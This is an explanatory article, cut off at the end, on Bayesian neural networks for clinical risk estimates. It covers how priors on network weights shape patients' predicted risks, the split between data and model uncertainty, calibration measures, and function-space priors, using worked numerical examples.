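# Priors and uncertainty in Bayesian deep learning for clinical risk estimates

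## Risk scores, neural networks and Bayesian uncertainty

Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods for training neural networks to give a measure of uncertainty with their predictions. Its natural use in medicine is the clinical risk score, which estimates from a patient's record the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Instead of the single risk an ordinary network gives each patient, a Bayesian neural network gives a distribution of possible risks, which is wider when the network is more uncertain.

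British general practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a person's chance of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, often when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. The CRASH calculator estimates the chance of death or severe disability six months after a traumatic brain injury. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, note that researchers publish thousands of such models a year and that most output a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty. CRASH, however, also gives a 95% interval, which runs from 47.7% to 69.3% for a hypothetical 54-year-old with an estimated risk of 59%.

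### From a patient's record to a risk

Many scores do their arithmetic on the scale of log odds. SAPS 3, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score used in intensive care, adds up points for a patient's condition on admission, and an equation turns the total into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of dying in hospital. The standard equation, given in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score 3 Performance in Austrian COVID-19 Patients*, is

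$$z = -32.6659 + 7.3068 \times \ln(\text{score} + 20.5958).$$

A score of 42 gives a logit of −2.44. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the logit into a risk between 0 and 1, here 8.0%. A logit of 0 corresponds to a risk of 50%, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The same study lists two other equations for this score. For 42 points, the one for Central Europe gives a risk of 5.5%, and the one recalibrated for Austrian patients with COVID-19 gives 12.0%.

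A neural network replaces the points and the equation with a much longer calculation. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the standard form: a stack of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$,

$$h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(w^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

The bottom layer, $h^{(0)}$, is the patient's data $x$. In a risk model, the top layer is a single number called the logit. The logit, $f_w(x)$, depends on both the data and the weights $w$, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training starts from random weights and moves them in many small steps towards values that fit the outcomes of past patients.

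In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) built a network to predict death in hospital from patient records. It converts medications, laboratory results and the words of clinical notes into lists of numbers, groups them by day, and runs them through layers that carry information from one day to the next. It then adds fixed facts such as age and gender and computes one output. Hospitals have also begun to use deep-learning scores on the ward. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), some of them employees of the company VUNO, studied the introduction of one such score, DeepCARS, in Korean secondary hospitals.

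Dusenberry and colleagues built a network with 6.16 million weights and trained it on records from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database of 46,520 patients. With so many more weights than patients, many settings of the weights fit the records about equally well, so networks that are equally accurate overall can disagree about an individual patient.

### Bayes' rule for the weights

Ordinary training settles on one best-fitting set of weights. The risk computed from that set is the plug-in risk. The Bayesian approach gives every possible set of weights a probability and then revises those probabilities in the light of the data $D$, using Bayes' rule:

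$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\,p(D \mid w)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, the distribution assigned to the weights before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outcomes if the weights were $w$. For deaths and survivals it is a product over patients, with a factor $\sigma(f_w(x_i))$ for each patient who died and $1-\sigma(f_w(x_i))$ for each who lived. The left-hand side, $p(w \mid D)$, is the posterior. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

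As a toy example of the rule, suppose the weights could take only two settings, which give a certain kind of patient a risk of 5% and 20%, respectively. A modeller considers them equally likely. The hospital has treated twenty such patients and one of them died. The likelihood is $0.05 \times 0.95^{19} = 0.0189$ for the 5% setting and $0.20 \times 0.80^{19} = 0.0029$ for the 20% setting, so the posterior probabilities are 87% and 13%, and the average risk is 7.0%. A second modeller, who was initially 90% sure of the higher setting, gets an average risk of 13.7% from the same data. If the hospital had treated 200 such patients and ten had died, both modellers would have arrived at 5.0%. The prior matters when data are scarce, as they often are for any one kind of patient.

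To predict for a new patient $x^*$, the Bayesian averages over the whole posterior:

$$p(y^*=1 \mid x^*, D) = \int \sigma(f_w(x^*))\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(f_{w_m}(x^*)).$$

In practice, a computer evaluates the sum on the right by drawing $M$ sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and running the patient's record through the network once for each set. The resulting $M$ risks are a sample from the patient's risk distribution, and their average estimates the posterior mean risk. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026) uses 200 draws per patient to predict dry mouth after radiotherapy, and the benchmark of uncertainty methods in *probly* (2026) uses 100.

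Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a network of realistic size because $p(D)$ is an integral over millions of weights. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior, most often with variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to it.

### Two patients with the same central risk

In a hypothetical example, a Bayesian network produces a normal distribution of logits for each of two patients, A and B. Both distributions are centred on −2.4, which the sigmoid converts to a risk of 8.3%. Patient A resembles many people in the training records, and the standard deviation of A's logit is 0.2. Patient B has an unusual combination of findings, and the standard deviation of B's logit is 1.2.

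A 95% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. For patient A, that is −2.79 to −2.01 on the logit scale, or a risk between about 5.8% and 11.8%. For patient B, it is −4.75 to −0.05, or a risk between about 0.9% and 49%. Because of the sigmoid, B's interval extends about 7 percentage points below 8.3% but about 40 above it. Reporting only the central estimate would give both patients a risk of 8.3%.

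Spreads as wide as B's occur in practice. Riley and colleagues fitted a regression model for death within 30 days of a heart attack to 40,830 patients, and another of the same kind to a random 500 of them. The model fitted to 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 58%.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Patients A and B differ in model uncertainty but not in data uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty would remain even if the true risk were known. For example, about eight of a hundred people with a true risk of exactly 8.3% will die, but no one can tell which. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about the true risk itself, because the data are limited. It is small for A and large for B. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether they can be reduced. More training data reduce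 model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

For an outcome $y$ that either happens or does not, the two parts add up exactly. If $p$ is a patient's risk and the averages run over that patient's risk distribution, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where the average of $p(1-p)$ is data uncertainty and the variance of $p$ is model uncertainty. Model uncertainty makes up about 0.3% of the total for patient A and about 15% for patient B. So even for B most of the doubt about the outcome is plain chance. The 15% is still the part that bears on treatment, because a true risk of 1% and a true risk of 49% call for different care. It also disappears once someone averages the risk distribution into a single probability. As Dusenberry and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the split between the two kinds from the averaged figure alone.

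The size of model uncertainty also depends on whether it is measured on the logit or the risk scale. A small error $s$ in the logit becomes an error of about $s \times p(1-p)$ in the risk $p$, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logit amounts to 1.5 percentage points at a risk of 8.3% and 5 points at a risk of 50%. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, both kinds of uncertainty were highest for patients with predicted risks near 50% and fell towards 0% and 100%. The sigmoid probably causes at least some of that pattern, regardless of what the network learned about those patients.

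Data uncertainty is irreducible only in the sense that collecting the same variables from more patients does not reduce it. A new variable, such as a blood test, can reduce it, because a risk is always the risk of a group. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. Adding a predictor changes the group, and the risk changes with it. On this view, no risk is truly individual, and "the true risk" of patient B means the event rate among people whose records look like B's.

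Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much a posterior over weights is likely to miss. They trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When only the random training sample varied, the range that held 95% of a patient's estimates was on average 22 percentage points wide with 400 training patients and 4 points wide with 10,000. They then also varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients, drawn from a synthetic copy of the real records, the average range was now 39 points. Bayes' rule applied to the weights of one network, fitted to one set of records, deals with the limited sample and leaves the rest out. Patient B's interval could therefore be too narrow even if the posterior were exact. (Barreñada and colleagues call the effect of a limited sample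 "estimation uncertainty" and keep "model uncertainty" for the effect of modelling choices, so the term is narrower in their work than in most writing on neural networks.)

### Calibration and the other measures

A risk model is calibrated if its estimated risks match observed frequencies. Under the usual clinical definition, given in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), 10 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the event. The paper shows why calibration matters by comparing two British models of cardiovascular risk, validated on two million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a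 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other measure.

Calibration is a property of groups and gives little information about a single patient. Suppose a model gives a thousand people a risk of 10%, but half of them have a true risk of 2% and the other half 18%. About a hundred will have the event, so the model will look perfectly calibrated. A model can therefore be well calibrated without distinguishing one patient from another.

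AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of four other measures that recur in the literature on uncertain risk models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, even though 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted.

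Negative log-likelihood, also called log loss, is $-\ln p$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it does not, where $p$ is the estimated risk. For a patient with an estimated risk of death of 8.3%, the loss is 0.09 if the patient survives and 2.49 if the patient dies. For a patient with an estimated risk of 1% who dies, it is 4.61. The true risks give the lowest total loss on average, so the measure favors models with both good ranking and good calibration, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

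To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group patients by estimated risk, find the gap between the average estimate and the observed event rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If 900 patients have an average estimate of 5% and 6% of them die, and another 100 have an average estimate of 40% and 30% die, the error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percentage points. Grouping the same patients differently can change the result.

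Selective prediction means setting aside the cases a model is most uncertain about and scoring it on the rest. The share of cases kept is the coverage. The pneumonitis researchers, for instance, compared their model's clinical usefulness at several levels of coverage. Scoring a model on only its most certain patients uses a different, and often easier, set of cases than scoring it on everyone.

### From prior to decision

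Patient B's interval of 0.9% to 49% depends on choices unrelated to patient B, starting with the prior. In the *probly* benchmark, the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero for one set of images, and of 0.05 around the value from an earlier training run for another. An algorithm then approximates the posterior, and the approximation may be narrower or wider than the true posterior. Next, a summary reduces the risk distribution to an interval or a single figure for the clinician. The single figure is either the plug-in risk or the posterior mean risk, which *Progression to the mean* (2026) compares for clinical prediction models. The clinician then makes a decision, typically by comparing the figure with a treatment threshold, the risk above which treating should do more good than harm. Errors at each step carry over into the later ones.

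## What a prior on network weights implies about patients' risks

A prior is easiest to judge when the numbers it covers mean something to a clinician. They do in logistic regression, the method behind many conventional risk scores. A logistic regression has no hidden layers, and its logit is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the patient's data:

$$f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p.$$

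Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. Then $e^{\beta_1}$ is an odds ratio: the odds of the event for a patient with diabetes, divided by the odds for an otherwise identical patient without it. A prior on $\beta_1$ therefore describes how much the odds could plausibly differ between these two patients.

### Priors on odds ratios

One family of priors for this purpose is the log-F, with density

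$$p(\beta) \propto \frac{e^{m\beta/2}}{(1+e^{\beta})^m}.$$

The prior centres on an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect, and a larger $m$ pulls the coefficient more strongly towards no effect. *Progression to the mean* gives the 95% range of odds ratios for three values of $m$. The last column below applies each range to a patient whose risk would otherwise be 7%, the 30-day death rate in the heart attack trial that the paper uses.

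| Prior | 95% range for the odds ratio | Standard deviation of $\beta$ | Resulting risk, starting from 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-F(1,1) | 1/648 to 648 | 3.1 | 0.01% to 98% |
| log-F(2,2) | 1/39 to 39 | 1.8 | 0.2% to 75% |
| log-F(5,5) | 1/7.1 to 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.0% to 35% |

A cardiologist can read this table and object to it. Log-F(1,1) is a very weak prior because it allows a single finding to raise a 7% risk to 98%, which few cardiologists would accept. A prior's strength can also be expressed as a number of patients. A log-F(m,m) prior has the same effect as adding two invented records to the data, one with the event and one without, each counted $m/2$ times. Both records have $x_1 = 1$ and zeros everywhere else. Log-F(2,2) therefore carries the weight of two patients, and log-F(5,5) the weight of five.

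When events are rare, a prior with only two patients' worth of information can change a result greatly. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 2,992 births after which 17 babies died. Ten of the pregnancies had hydramnios, an excess of amniotic fluid, and one of those ten babies died. Without a prior, a model with seven other factors gave hydramnios an odds ratio of 50.9, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 377. A log-F(1,1) prior lowered the estimate to 21.9, and a log-F(2,2) prior to 7.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 108. Nobody knows the true odds ratio, and in the paper's simulations log-F(2,2) understated some associations that were truly strong. But the prior is an explicit assumption, so readers who doubt the 7.8 can see what it depends on.

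Modellers usually leave the intercept out of such priors. The intercept sets the general level of risk, so a prior centred on zero would pull every patient's predicted risk towards 50%. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) notes that when the intercept is free, the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate.

Log-F(5,5) is almost the same as a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), which also gives a 95% range of 1/7.1 to 7.1 for a single odds ratio. This prior is fairly cautious for one coefficient but less so for a whole model. With 20 standardised predictors (each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1), an N(0,1) prior on every coefficient gives a typical patient's logit a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5. About 30% of the prior probability then lies on risks below 1% or above 99%. Coefficients that each look reasonable can add up to an unreasonable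 risk, and a neural network has far more of them.

### Why a single network weight has no clinical meaning

A network with one hidden layer of $H$ units computes

$$a_j = c_j + \sum_k u_{jk}\,x_k, \qquad f = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi(a_j).$$

The $u_{jk}$ are input weights, the $v_j$ are output weights, and $b$ and the $c_j$ are constants called biases. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns $a$ when $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

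If $x_1$ again marks diabetes, its effect on the logit now depends on $H$ input weights. Each is multiplied by its own output weight, and the patient's other data determine which units are active. No single weight represents the effect of diabetes, so a clinician has no basis for an opinion about any of them.

Different weights can also give identical predictions. In a ReLU unit with one input and no bias, an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 2 give the same result for every patient as an input weight of 5 and an output weight of 0.2. But an N(0,1) prior on each weight makes the first pair about 33,000 times as probable as the second. Renumbering the hidden units also leaves the predictions unchanged. Arbel and colleagues cite the number of weights as a further difficulty, and argue that the prior that matters most to a practitioner is the one the weights induce on the network's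 outputs.

Most applications default to the isotropic Gaussian prior, in which every weight is independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation. Researchers choose it largely because a better prior is hard to specify, according to Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik's *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026). Although its mathematics is well understood, Arbel and colleagues know of no theoretical evidence that it is preferable to other distributions. In October 2026, *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity* still described the choice of prior as important but difficult.

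### From weights to a patient's logit

A prior on a network's weights implies a distribution of risks for a patient before the network is trained on any data, and a clinician can judge that distribution. It comes from holding the patient's record $x$ fixed and drawing the weights from the prior.

Each output weight has mean zero and is independent of everything else, so the logit has mean zero as well. For the variance, the products $v_j\phi(a_j)$ of different units are uncorrelated, again because the output weights are independent with mean zero. Their variances therefore add up:

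$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sigma_b^2 + H\,\sigma_v^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(a)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the output bias and $\sigma_v^2$ that of each output weight. The value $a$ inside a unit is normal with variance $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2\sum_k x_k^2$, where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$ are the variances of the hidden biases and input weights. A ReLU discards the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(a)^2]$ is half that variance.

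Suppose a network has 20 standardised inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and an N(0,1) prior on every weight and bias. A typical patient's squared inputs sum to about 20, so the input to each unit has variance $1 + 20 = 21$. The unit's mean squared output is half that, 10.5, so the logit has variance $1 + 100 \times 10.5 = 1{,}051$ and a standard deviation of 32.4.

Risks of 1% and 99% correspond to logits of −4.6 and 4.6, each only 0.14 prior standard deviations from the centre. The prior therefore puts about 89% of its probability on risks below 1% or above 99%, and only about 4% on risks between 1% and 20%. Before seeing any data, the modeller has in effect assumed that most patients are nearly certain either to have the event or to avoid it.

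The cause is the factor $H$, because every extra unit adds variance. With 500 units instead of 100, the extreme share rises to 95%. Dividing the output-weight variance by the number of units removes the dependence, and dividing the input-weight variance by the number of inputs tames the other layer:

| Variance of each output weight | Variance of each input weight | Standard deviation of the logit | Prior probability of a risk below 1% or above 99% |
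|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32.4 | 89% |
| 1/100 | 1 | 3.4 | 17.5% |
| 1/100 | 1/20 | 1.4 | 0.1% |

The biases have a variance of 1 throughout, and the shares are calculated as if the logit were normal, which is very nearly true with 100 units. With both layers scaled, the middle 95% of prior risks runs from about 6% to 94%. All three rows use "Gaussian priors on the weights", so a reader can learn little from that phrase alone about what a study assumed.

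The same effect appears in much larger networks. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) drew the weights of an image classifier from normal priors of different scales. With a small scale, the untrained network gave all ten classes nearly equal probability. With a large scale, it put almost all the probability on one class. After training, however, the scale had almost no effect on confidence.

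The averaged prediction can be moderate even when the individual prior risks are extreme. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) suggests that under a wide prior nearly every sampled network may be overconfident while their average is still well calibrated. In the worked example, the average prior risk is 50% under both priors, because a logit and its negative are equally probable, but the risks are distributed very differently. Model uncertainty accounts for about 95% of the variance in the outcome when the logit standard deviation is 32.4, and about 58% when it is 3.4.

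An average prior risk of 50% is also a poor starting point for most clinical events. If the event rate is 7%, centring the output bias on the corresponding logit, −2.6, makes the median prior risk 7%. But if the logit's standard deviation is still 3.4, the average prior risk is about 25%, because the sigmoid stretches the upper half of the distribution, as it did for patient B. Bringing the average down to 7% would require moving the centre to about −5.7 or reducing the spread. With thousands of patients, the data soon correct the general level of risk anyway.

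### Other families of priors

Other priors on weights differ from the Gaussian mainly in their tails, which determine the probability of a very large weight. The table gives the probability that a single weight lies more than 5 units from zero when each distribution has a scale of 1.

| Prior on a weight | Density proportional to | Probability beyond ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-w^2/2}$ | about 1 in 1.7 million |
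| Laplace | $e^{-\lvert w\rvert}$ | 1 in 148 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | $(1+w^2/3)^{-2}$ | 1 in 65 |
| Cauchy | $(1+w^2)^{-1}$ | 1 in 8 |

The prior's shape determines how strongly it pulls weights towards zero during fitting. Finding the single most probable set of weights given the data and a Gaussian prior means minimising the usual training loss plus a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay. This pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. A Laplace prior penalises absolute size, so the pull is the same for large and small weights. A Cauchy prior pulls hard on small weights and barely at all on very large ones. Heavy-tailed priors therefore suit a modeller who expects most connections to be unimportant and a few to be strong.

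*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) examined the weights of networks trained without a Bayesian prior. In fully connected networks, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the weights had heavy tails. Neighbouring weights were strongly correlated in image networks. Priors with these features improved results on several image datasets. Many networks for tabular patient data are fully connected, so the heavy tails are probably the more relevant finding for risk scores, though Fortuin and colleagues tested these priors on images.

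Many heavy-tailed priors are scale mixtures of Gaussians, in which each weight is normal given its standard deviation, and the standard deviation is random. The popular horseshoe prior sets each weight's standard deviation to the product of a scale shared by all weights and a local scale that is usually small and occasionally huge. It shrinks most weights almost to zero but barely changes a few.

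Arnstad and colleagues extended this idea in 2026 with the Dirichlet scale mixture. For the weight from input $k$ into hidden unit $j$,

$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}\big), \qquad (\xi_{j1},\dots,\xi_{jp}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha).$$

Here $\tau$ is a scale for the whole layer and $\lambda_j$ a scale for unit $j$. The shares $\xi_{jk}$ follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for positive shares that sum to 1. The inputs to unit $j$ therefore split a fixed total variance, $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$. With 20 inputs, the split is about as concentrated as if 18 inputs had equal shares when $\alpha = 10$, and as if about three did when $\alpha = 0.1$.

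This restores a little clinical meaning, since a doctor may well have a view on whether a few findings or many drive the risk. Arnstad and colleagues also set the scale of $\tau$ from a guess at how many predictors matter. They tested the prior on a simulated linear regression with ten predictors, five of which had no effect. It kept a truly zero coefficient closer to zero than the horseshoe did, but it also shrank the weakest real effect more. They saw the clearest advantages with correlated predictors and moderately small datasets, which many hospital studies have. However, such a prior could shrink the effect of a rare but real risk factor much as it shrinks noise.

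### What width and depth do to the prior

The variance formula gives the spread of one patient's logit, but the prior also links patients to one another. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s what happens when $H$ grows and the output-weight variance shrinks as $1/H$. The logit is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes normal. The logits of any group of patients become jointly normal as well, which makes the prior on the whole function a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is fully described by its mean and by the covariance between each pair of patients, here

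$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = \sigma_b^2 + H\sigma_v^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(a)\,\phi(a')\big].$$

For ReLU units, if $s$ and $s'$ are the standard deviations of $a$ and $a'$ and $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is their correlation, the expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(a)\,\phi(a')\big] = \frac{s\,s'}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

In the worked example with output-weight variance 1/100, two patients whose standardised records have nothing in common (a dot product of zero) still have logits with a prior correlation of 0.40. If the dot product is 10, half its value for two identical records, the correlation is 0.66. These correlations determine how far an outcome in one patient shifts the estimate for another. A clinician could question whether they are reasonable, but could hardly do so for a prior on the weights.

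Arbel and colleagues report that later researchers extended Neal's result to deep networks and to most modern designs. But the infinite-width limit is a simplification. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list three drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights: the hidden units do not come to represent useful features of the data, different outputs of an infinitely wide network become independent, and the weights of trained networks are in fact dependent and heavy-tailed. Independent outputs would be a strange assumption for a network that predicts both kidney failure and death. Apollonio and colleagues study a prior in which all weights leaving a hidden unit share one random variance. In the infinite-width limit, this prior gives a mixture of Gaussian processes, and the outputs stay dependent.

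At finite width, the logit's prior has heavier tails than the normal distribution it approaches as width grows. Given the values in the last hidden layer, the logit is exactly normal, but its variance depends on those values, which change with each draw of the weights. The prior is therefore a scale mixture of normals, as *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves for deep ReLU networks. In the example with scaled output weights and 100 hidden units, the variance has a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.3 across draws, so the mixture is close to a single normal. With four units, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean.

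The departure grows with depth. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, describe tails by a number $\beta$ (unrelated to the regression coefficients above), where the probability of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-x^\beta}$. The Gaussian has $\beta = 2$ and the Laplace $\beta = 1$. They proved that with Gaussian weights a unit in layer $\ell$ has $\beta = 2/\ell$ before the nonlinearity is applied. In the fourth layer $\beta$ is 1/2, which gives a much heavier tail than the Laplace. A million draws from a network with four units per layer roughly agreed with this result. With Laplace weights $\beta$ is half as large, $1/\ell$. The same Gaussian prior on weights therefore makes occasional extreme logits more likely in a deep, narrow network than in a shallow, wide one.

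### Patients unlike the training data

Training data change the prior on a network's weights only where they carry information about those weights. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise version of this in a short lemma. If an input is zero for every training example, its weights never affect a training prediction. If the prior also treats those weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior.

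If the training hospital never prescribed a drug, the weights on that drug's column are still random draws from the prior, and a new patient who takes the drug adds one of these draws to the input of each hidden unit. Suppose that the network has 100 hidden units, that half of them are active for this patient, and that the output weights have kept roughly the size their prior gave them. With output-weight variance 1/100, the drug adds a standard deviation of about 0.7 to the logit. A patient with a central logit of −2.4, a risk of 8.3%, would have a 95% interval from about 2% to 27% from the drug's weights alone. With output-weight variance 1, the added standard deviation is about 7 and the interval covers practically every possible risk, a difference that comes entirely from the prior and not from the data.

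The lemma extends to combinations of inputs. Total bilirubin, a liver test, is the sum of direct and indirect bilirubin, so a dataset that includes all three leaves one combination of their weights undetermined. If a coding error in another hospital's records means the values no longer add up, the network multiplies the discrepancy by random weights.

Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect on images, using a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. On ordinary test photographs, their Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the single most probable network. On heavily pixelated photographs, it scored 44%, against 69% for the single network. The prior peaks at zero, so the single network's undetermined weights are zero and the unfamiliar input does not affect its output. Priors that gave a small variance to directions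 absent from the training data helped, but Laplace priors did not solve the problem.

Accuracy is only part of what matters in medicine. For the patient on the unknown drug, the single network would give the same risk as if the patient were not taking it, with no warning, while the Bayesian network would at least give a wide distribution. That distribution is a useful warning, but the prior sets its width arbitrarily.

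Even without a new drug, the prior on the logit widens as a patient moves away from the average. If all 20 inputs in the example lie three standard deviations from their means, the logit's prior standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 9.6, and 63% of the prior probability falls on risks below 1% or above 99%. Collecting more data does not necessarily remove the prior's influence. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) found that the spread of predictions did not shrink when the number of training examples grew in proportion to the sizes of the network and its input. Model builders who enlarge the network whenever they get more records may therefore gain less certainty than they expect.

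An early experiment shows how much the family of priors can matter for unfamiliar cases. Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, trained small networks, with at most 20 ordinary units in a layer, on four datasets of wine chemistry, influenza virus sequences, simulated data and handwritten digits. They left some classes out of the training data, then tested the networks on examples from those classes. They counted a false positive when a network assigned such an example to a known class with more than 95% probability.

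| Prior on the weights | Wines | Influenza subtypes | Simulated data | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 22.8% | 9.8% |
| Normal | 6.3% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Cauchy, cut off at ±5 | 8.3% | 0.2% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| Laplace | 4.2% | under 0.1% | 14.8% | 6.1% |

No prior was best everywhere. The wine figures differ by only one or two bottles, but the influenza figures differ by a factor of at least 40. Accuracy on the known classes varied by a few points at most, so it hardly reflected these differences. On influenza, the normal prior had the highest rate of confident correct answers for known subtypes but also the most false positives for unknown ones. A hospital that chose its prior by performance on patients with known diseases could therefore pick the one whose model is worst at recognising a disease absent from its training data.

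## Priors on predictions and priors learned from data

A prior on weights determines patients' predicted risks only indirectly, through the network's width, depth and scaling. With a function-space prior, the modeller first decides which logits are plausible for which patients, then looks for a network that produces such logits before it is trained on any outcomes.

### Choosing a distribution over logits

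The usual choice is a Gaussian process. A very wide network has one already, but its mean and covariance follow from the weights. Here the modeller picks them outright, often as a constant mean $m$ and the radial basis function (RBF) covariance

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The centre $m$ sets the typical logit, and the spread $s$ sets how far patients' logits vary around it. If 7% of patients have the event, a centre of −2.6 gives a typical patient that risk, and a spread of 1 puts the middle 95% of prior risks between about 1% and 35%.

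The length scale $\ell$ sets how different two patients must be before one patient's outcome gives little information about the other's risk. If age is standardised, one standard deviation is 15 years, and $\ell = 1$, then the logits of two patients who differ only by 15 years in age have a prior correlation of 0.61. With a spread of 1, there is a 95% prior probability that the older patient's odds are between 1/5.7 and 5.7 times the younger patient's, a range that a cardiologist can compare with experience.

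The same length scale fails once there are many variables. Two random patients with 20 independent standardised variables have a squared distance of about 40, so with $\ell = 1$ their logits have a correlation of about 2 in a billion, and data from other patients barely inform the prediction for a new one. Raising $\ell$ to 6.3 raises the correlation to 0.61, but a 15-year age difference can then change the odds by a factor of only about 1.4. A prior for clinical records therefore needs a separate length scale for each variable, or a better way to measure distance.

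### Fitting a network to the chosen prior

One way to impose the Gaussian process is to adjust the weight prior until the untrained network approximates it. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, do this for a network with one wide hidden layer. They draw 512 sets of outputs from the network's prior and 512 from the Gaussian process, at the same inputs, and measure the distance between the two collections. Gradient descent then adjusts the prior variances of the weights and biases, along with the shape of the activation function $\phi$, to reduce this distance.

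Their measure is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which for a single patient is $(m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logit under each prior. With a target standard deviation of 1, the distance is 986 for the 20-input network with unscaled N(0,1) weights, whose logit had a standard deviation of 32.4, and 0.16 for the version with both layers scaled. For several patients, the distance also depends on the correlations between their logits, which the activation function affects.

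In their tests, learning the activation alone did not match the chosen prior well, but learning it together with the variances did, for both one-dimensional and 16-dimensional inputs. The shallow network performed as well as or better than an earlier approach that needed a deep network and a much more complicated weight prior. The experiments show that the method can reproduce a chosen prior, but they used synthetic targets and a two-dimensional classification problem, so it is still unclear whether this helps with patient records.

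The alternative is to leave the weights alone and put the Gaussian process into the training objective. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, minimise

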